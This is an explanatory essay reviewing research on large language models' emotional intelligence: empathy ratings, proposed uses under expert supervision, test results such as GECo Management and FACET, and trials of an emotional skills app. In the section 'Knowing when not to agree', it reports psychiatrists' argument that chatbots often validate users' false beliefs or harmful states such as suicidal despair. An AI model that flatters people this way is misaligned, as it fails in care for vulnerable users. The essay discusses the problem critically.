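Wenger and colleagues also asked people how much effort the responder had made. The more effort people saw in a reply, the more empathic they found it, as Perry would predict. But they credited the AI with more effort than the humans, even though they knew it was an AI. Perhaps they judged effort by the finished text, in which case an AI can send part of the signal Perry describes without making the effort.

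Other comparisons with accurate labels have had different results. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which AI and human replies made people feel equally heard once both were labelled accurately. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports a study of therapy transcripts in which readers rated the human ones much higher after learning who had written each. The results seem to depend on how good the human replies are and what people want from them.

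Inzlicht and Perry have since reviewed this research with Desmond Ong and Amit Goldenberg. In *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), they agree that AI's language gets higher ratings for empathy, that labeling it as AI lowers those ratings, and that people still prefer human empathy. Many of the 23 studies they cover are short-term, as APS Observer's *Teaching* notes. Schlegel suggests in her post that acting as if it cares may be enough for some uses of AI, including caregiving robots, but a rating of one message is weak evidence of how months of talking to such a robot would go.

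### Why ratings cannot reveal feelings

None of these experiments bears on whether a model feels anything. In the first study by Rubin and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote for both groups and only the recipients' beliefs differed, so nothing that happened inside the model can explain why one group gave higher ratings.

High ratings are no better as evidence of feeling. The psychologist Mark Thornton argues, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, that an LLM's sympathy is "a synthesis of human empathy", a kind of average of the many consoling messages in its training data. A model trained on these would produce warm sentences whether or not it felt anything. Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT used the language of shared feeling while also stating that it cannot share feelings as humans do. Such denials are equally weak evidence, because developers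 can train a model to claim feelings or to deny them.

Researchers on both sides mostly assume that the models feel nothing. Wenger and colleagues write that AI "lacks emotional experience", and Perry told a conference, according to Nautilus, that a chatbot claiming to feel your pain is "just faking it". They may well be right, but their experiments did not show this. Testing it would require a theory of what produces feelings and a way to look for that inside a model, rather than in what it writes. Without these, Schlegel and her co-authors' wording, "may remain out of reach", is easier to defend.

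## What uses did she propose, and why under expert supervision?

Schlegel and her co-authors have suggested using LLMs for tasks ranging from drafting test questions to talking with people in distress. These uses differ in what happens when the model makes a mistake. A researcher can discard a bad test question before using it, but a bad reply from a mental health chatbot reaches the user at once.

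### Drafting tests and training material

Researchers normally develop an emotional intelligence test by interviewing people to collect emotional situations, then spend years validating it. Schlegel and colleagues propose that an LLM could write the initial pool of questions. They add that an LLM "cannot replace the pilot and validation studies", which is sensible because ChatGPT-4's questions were uneven.

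In their Springer Nature Communities post, the researchers also suggest using an LLM to write training scenarios for healthcare or hospitality staff to discuss, or for social and emotional learning, which teaches people to understand and manage feelings. (Medical Xpress used its own wording when it mentioned role-plays for social workers, an idea often linked to Schlegel.) Mistakes matter even less in training than in a test, because a trainer can use a doubtful scenario to start a discussion.

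Other researchers already work this way. Psychologists designed the templates for FACET, the set of 480 questions that Lv and colleagues gave to GPT-5 and eight other models. An OpenAI model drafted a small pilot set, which the psychologists rewrote. Claude Sonnet 4 then used 228 rewritten questions as examples to produce more than 800 candidates, which the psychologists corrected and cut down to the final set.

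### Education, coaching and conflict management

These three fields come from the joint press release. According to the University of Geneva's English version, the results pave the way for AI in such fields "provided it is used and supervised by experts". The statement is unattributed there, but the University of Bern's German version credits it to the researchers jointly (*den Forschenden zufolge*), so it is fair to call it Schlegel's view but not to quote it as her words. The release's opening summary lists the same three fields without the condition.

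Neither version defines "expert" or "supervised". The expert could be a psychologist, a teacher, a mediator or someone who knows how LLMs fail. Supervision could mean approving every message before it goes out, or reading a few transcripts once a month.

"Used" may be the most restrictive word in the sentence. If only experts may use the AI, a coach could ask a model for ideas between sessions and decide which to pass on, but the client would never talk to it. Schlegel and colleagues are less restrictive in the paper's conclusion, where they write that LLMs can at least "assist users in gaining new perspectives on emotional situations", and these users could be anyone.

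### Talking to people directly

Schlegel told Medical Xpress that the findings were "relevant for the development of" mental health chatbots, educational tutors and customer service avatars, a weaker claim than recommending them. The paper also mentions companion robots in healthcare. It describes older systems that newer AI models might improve, including online teaching agents that adapt to a learner's emotional state and tools that advise managers on morale.

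These uses are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the press release, because a company would have little reason to buy a customer service avatar if an expert had to approve each reply. They are compatible with expert supervision only if it can mean something less, such as experts testing the system beforehand and checking on it afterwards.

### If LLMs are so consistent, why supervise them?

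Schlegel and colleagues claim in their post that LLMs perform at their best in every interaction. If so, it is not obvious what an expert supervisor would add. The researchers also suggest that LLMs may make fewer errors because they draw on far more text than any one person's experience.

But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. DeepSeek V3 scored 85% on GECo Management in all ten runs, so it missed three of the 20 questions every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 68%, and its score varied noticeably between runs. A model that keeps making the same mistake may misjudge every similar case for all its users, so it could affect more people than a tired mediator who misjudges one case.

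Asking a second chatbot may not help much either, because the six models' results on individual questions were very similar. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.88. This is a good argument for human supervision, though Schlegel and colleagues do not make it.

The press release gives no reason for its condition. However, the limits that the researchers describe in the paper would justify some supervision:

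- The tests use clear, structured scenarios. Real conversations are often ambiguous or incomplete, and small changes to a prompt can disrupt an LLM's performance.
- The tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and the models learned mostly from Western text. Advice that is right in Bern may be inappropriate elsewhere.
- Nobody knows how the models arrive at their answers, so it is hard to predict whether the next version will do as well.

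Schlegel told Medical Xpress in June 2025 that the team planned to test LLMs in "less structured, real-life emotional conversations" and to look at cultural sensitivity. None of the recent publications listed on her University of Bern research page is a study of real conversations.

### The weeping colleague

Of the three fields in the press release, the study is most relevant to conflict management, because GECo Management is based on a theory of it. In the item about the dismissed colleague who starts crying ten minutes before a meeting, the test-taker will also take over his projects. Völker and colleagues label each response with one of the five strategies, which the theory classifies by assertiveness (concern for one's own interests) and cooperation (concern for the other person's).

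| Response | Strategy | Assertiveness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen until he has calmed down a bit, at the risk of being late | Compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Cancel the meeting and have coffee with him | Accommodation | Low | High |
| Say that the meeting is too important and offer to talk another day | Avoidance | Low | Low |
| Bring him along to plan the handover with the supervisor | Collaboration | High | High |
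| Cancel the meeting and start on the handover at once | Competition | High | Low |

According to the theory, the best strategy depends on the circumstances, and here they favour compromise. The colleague is too upset to be put off until later in the week, which counts against avoidance. The meeting also matters, which counts against cancelling it for coffee. Starting on the handover ignores his distress. Collaboration would mean asking a man in tears to help plan his own replacement in front of the boss, so it is a poor fit here even though it is high on both dimensions.

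The labels are imperfect, since the "avoider" arrives on time, which serves his own interests. But the answer is defensible, and experts also validated the test's answer key.

People tend to have a favourite strategy. Völker and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,104 people, and one group chose collaboration an average of 7.5 times out of 20, although it is correct only four times. A coach could use an LLM to suggest responses that a client habitually overlooks. The models' average of 75% on this test makes that plausible, provided the coach can recognise the bad suggestions.

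The item also includes context that a coach would otherwise have to add: the colleague is desperate, the two get along well and the meeting is in ten minutes. A real client might say only that a colleague "was a bit upset" and leave out the meeting. A model given one side of a conflict can offer advice that would be good in a different situation, and someone who knows the workplace is more likely to notice the mistake.

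### Do good scores lead to good behaviour?

There is some evidence that they do for people. Schlegel, de Jong and Boros (2025), in *Conflict management 101*, gave a workplace emotional intelligence test to 108 Executive MBA students with managerial experience. The students then watched videos in which "employees" raised a conflict, such as a disagreement over working hours, and responded on the spot, on camera. Another 262 people rated the recordings.

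Observers rated managers with higher scores, particularly for regulating their own emotions and managing other people's, as warmer, more competent and better at handling the conflict. The warmth and competence ratings statistically accounted for the whole link between test scores and rated effectiveness. The observers judged only how the managers responded, so the study does not show whether higher-scoring managers settle more disputes.

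This result supports using the test on managers but not on LLMs. People who choose good answers on paper have probably learned to do so partly by dealing with other people, which would explain why the two skills go together. An LLM learned from text and could have one skill without the other, so researchers have to check separately whether the two go together in LLMs.

### FACET: high scores, poor conversation

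Lv and colleagues did so in May 2026 with FACET, which has 300 questions with set answers and other items that ask the model to reply to someone with a problem. GPT-5 came second of nine models on the questions with set answers, in both English (54%) and Chinese (63%). Its replies ranked eighth in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, came sixth on the English questions with set answers but gave the best-rated English replies.

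In one Chinese example, a woman prepares a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had recently remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao identified the contrast that made the evening so hurtful. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered communication frameworks and a list of solutions.

The ratings came from an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in four steps:

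1. The judge saw two models' replies to the same message, without the models' names, and compared them using criteria written by psychologists. Separate criteria covered matching the user's mood, showing understanding, helping the user explore a feeling, helping to regulate it, and sounding natural.
2. It compared each pair again in the opposite order, because AI judges tend to favour whichever reply comes first.
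3. It chose a winner and graded the margin on five levels. Long replies carried a handicap. An English reply of 300 to 480 words, for example, had to be one level better just to draw.
4. Each result changed the two models' ratings, much as in chess, with big wins counting for more.

Gemini was also one of the nine contestants, but it does not seem to have favoured its own replies much, ranking its English ones seventh overall and last for emotion regulation. A more serious problem is that its ratings may differ from people's. Lv and colleagues compared candidate judges with three psychologists on 75 questions. Gemini agreed with the psychologists fairly well overall (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but least well on naturalness (0.57), which was GPT-5's worst category in both languages.

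The criteria also penalise lists and long replies, which may be useful from a coach even if they are annoying from a friend. GPT-5 came second in English but eighth in Chinese on emotion regulation, the category closest to coaching. So FACET does not show that GPT-5 gives bad advice. It also does not compare the models with people, and most of its items involve a single reply.

Even so, a model that ranks second at answering questions but eighth at replying shows something like the gap between people's best and usual performance, which Schlegel and colleagues thought LLMs would avoid. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but their developers would have to show this with conversations because a higher test score would not prove it.

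### Knowing when not to agree

Psychiatry academics Frances and Ruffalo make a similar argument about vulnerable users in *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026). They accept that chatbots beat people on emotional intelligence tests, but argue that these tests measure knowledge about emotions, not behaviour "unfolding over time in real relationships".

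Their main complaint is that chatbots agree too much. If someone is frightened because he believes his neighbours are spying on him, a good therapist would take the fear seriously while gently questioning the belief. They argue that a chatbot will often validate both. They have the same worry about suicidal despair, disordered eating and intense dependency, where a kind reply can make things worse.

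FACET suggests that failure to detect risk is not the whole explanation. One of its tasks is to grade the suicide risk in a case description on five levels, where guessing would be right 20% of the time on average. In English, GPT-5 was right 64% of the time and Gemini 72%. When the signs conflicted, most models overestimated the danger. A model might therefore grade the risk correctly when asked and still respond badly to the person at risk.

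Frances and Ruffalo propose a behavioural test in which chatbots and human clinicians would respond to stand-in users presenting realistic psychiatric problems. Judges, ideally experienced psychotherapists, would rate the responses without knowing which came from a machine. They would look at emotional understanding, boundaries and whether the responder questioned false beliefs. A chatbot would pass only if it did at least as well as the clinicians.

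They predict that current chatbots "would fail decisively", but they report no results. They support the claim that chatbots outperform people on tests with a 2023 study, not Schlegel's, in which an early version of ChatGPT had to write how characters in short stories would feel. Their proposal does offer a practical way for chatbots that talk to the public to be "supervised by experts", since clinicians would examine each new version before its release instead of reading every conversation.

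### An emotional skills app without an LLM

Even accurate knowledge of emotions may not do users much good. Schlegel is one of many co-authors on two large trials, both called ECoWeB, of an app that taught emotional skills to people aged 16 to 22 in Britain, Germany, Spain and Belgium. The app, which did not use an LLM, had lessons, videos, quizzes and exercises on subjects such as rumination and understanding emotions. It gave each user the two modules that matched their weakest areas. The researchers compared it with an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and with a simple mood diary.

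The first trial involved 1,262 people at higher risk of depression. Watkins, Warren and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional competence self-help app versus cognitive behavioural self-help app*, report that after three months the emotional skills app had done no better than the diary. The difference of 0.5 points on a 27-point depression scale could easily be chance. The CBT app beat the diary by 1.2 points, a small benefit that had faded by twelve months.

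The other trial enrolled 2,532 people without elevated risk and measured their wellbeing. Watkins, Warren and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional competence self-help mobile phone app versus cognitive behavioural self-help app*, found no difference between the three apps after three months. After twelve months, people given the emotional skills app had slightly lower wellbeing than those given the CBT app, but the 1.2-point gap was well below the three points the researchers considered meaningful.

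About half the participants in each trial did not complete the three-month assessment. In the wellbeing trial, only 47% used the emotional skills app as much as the researchers had intended, and a fire at a data centre took the apps offline for a month. The results may therefore reflect the difficulty of keeping young people using an app more than the value of emotional skills.

An LLM might help with that. Watkins and colleagues suggest that apps with more tailored feedback and more use of AI and chatbots might hold people's attention and work better. They also suggest adding support from a human professional, but note that the app could then serve fewer people. Schlegel's condition has the same drawback, because the more closely experts supervise each conversation, the fewer people an AI coach or tutor can help.
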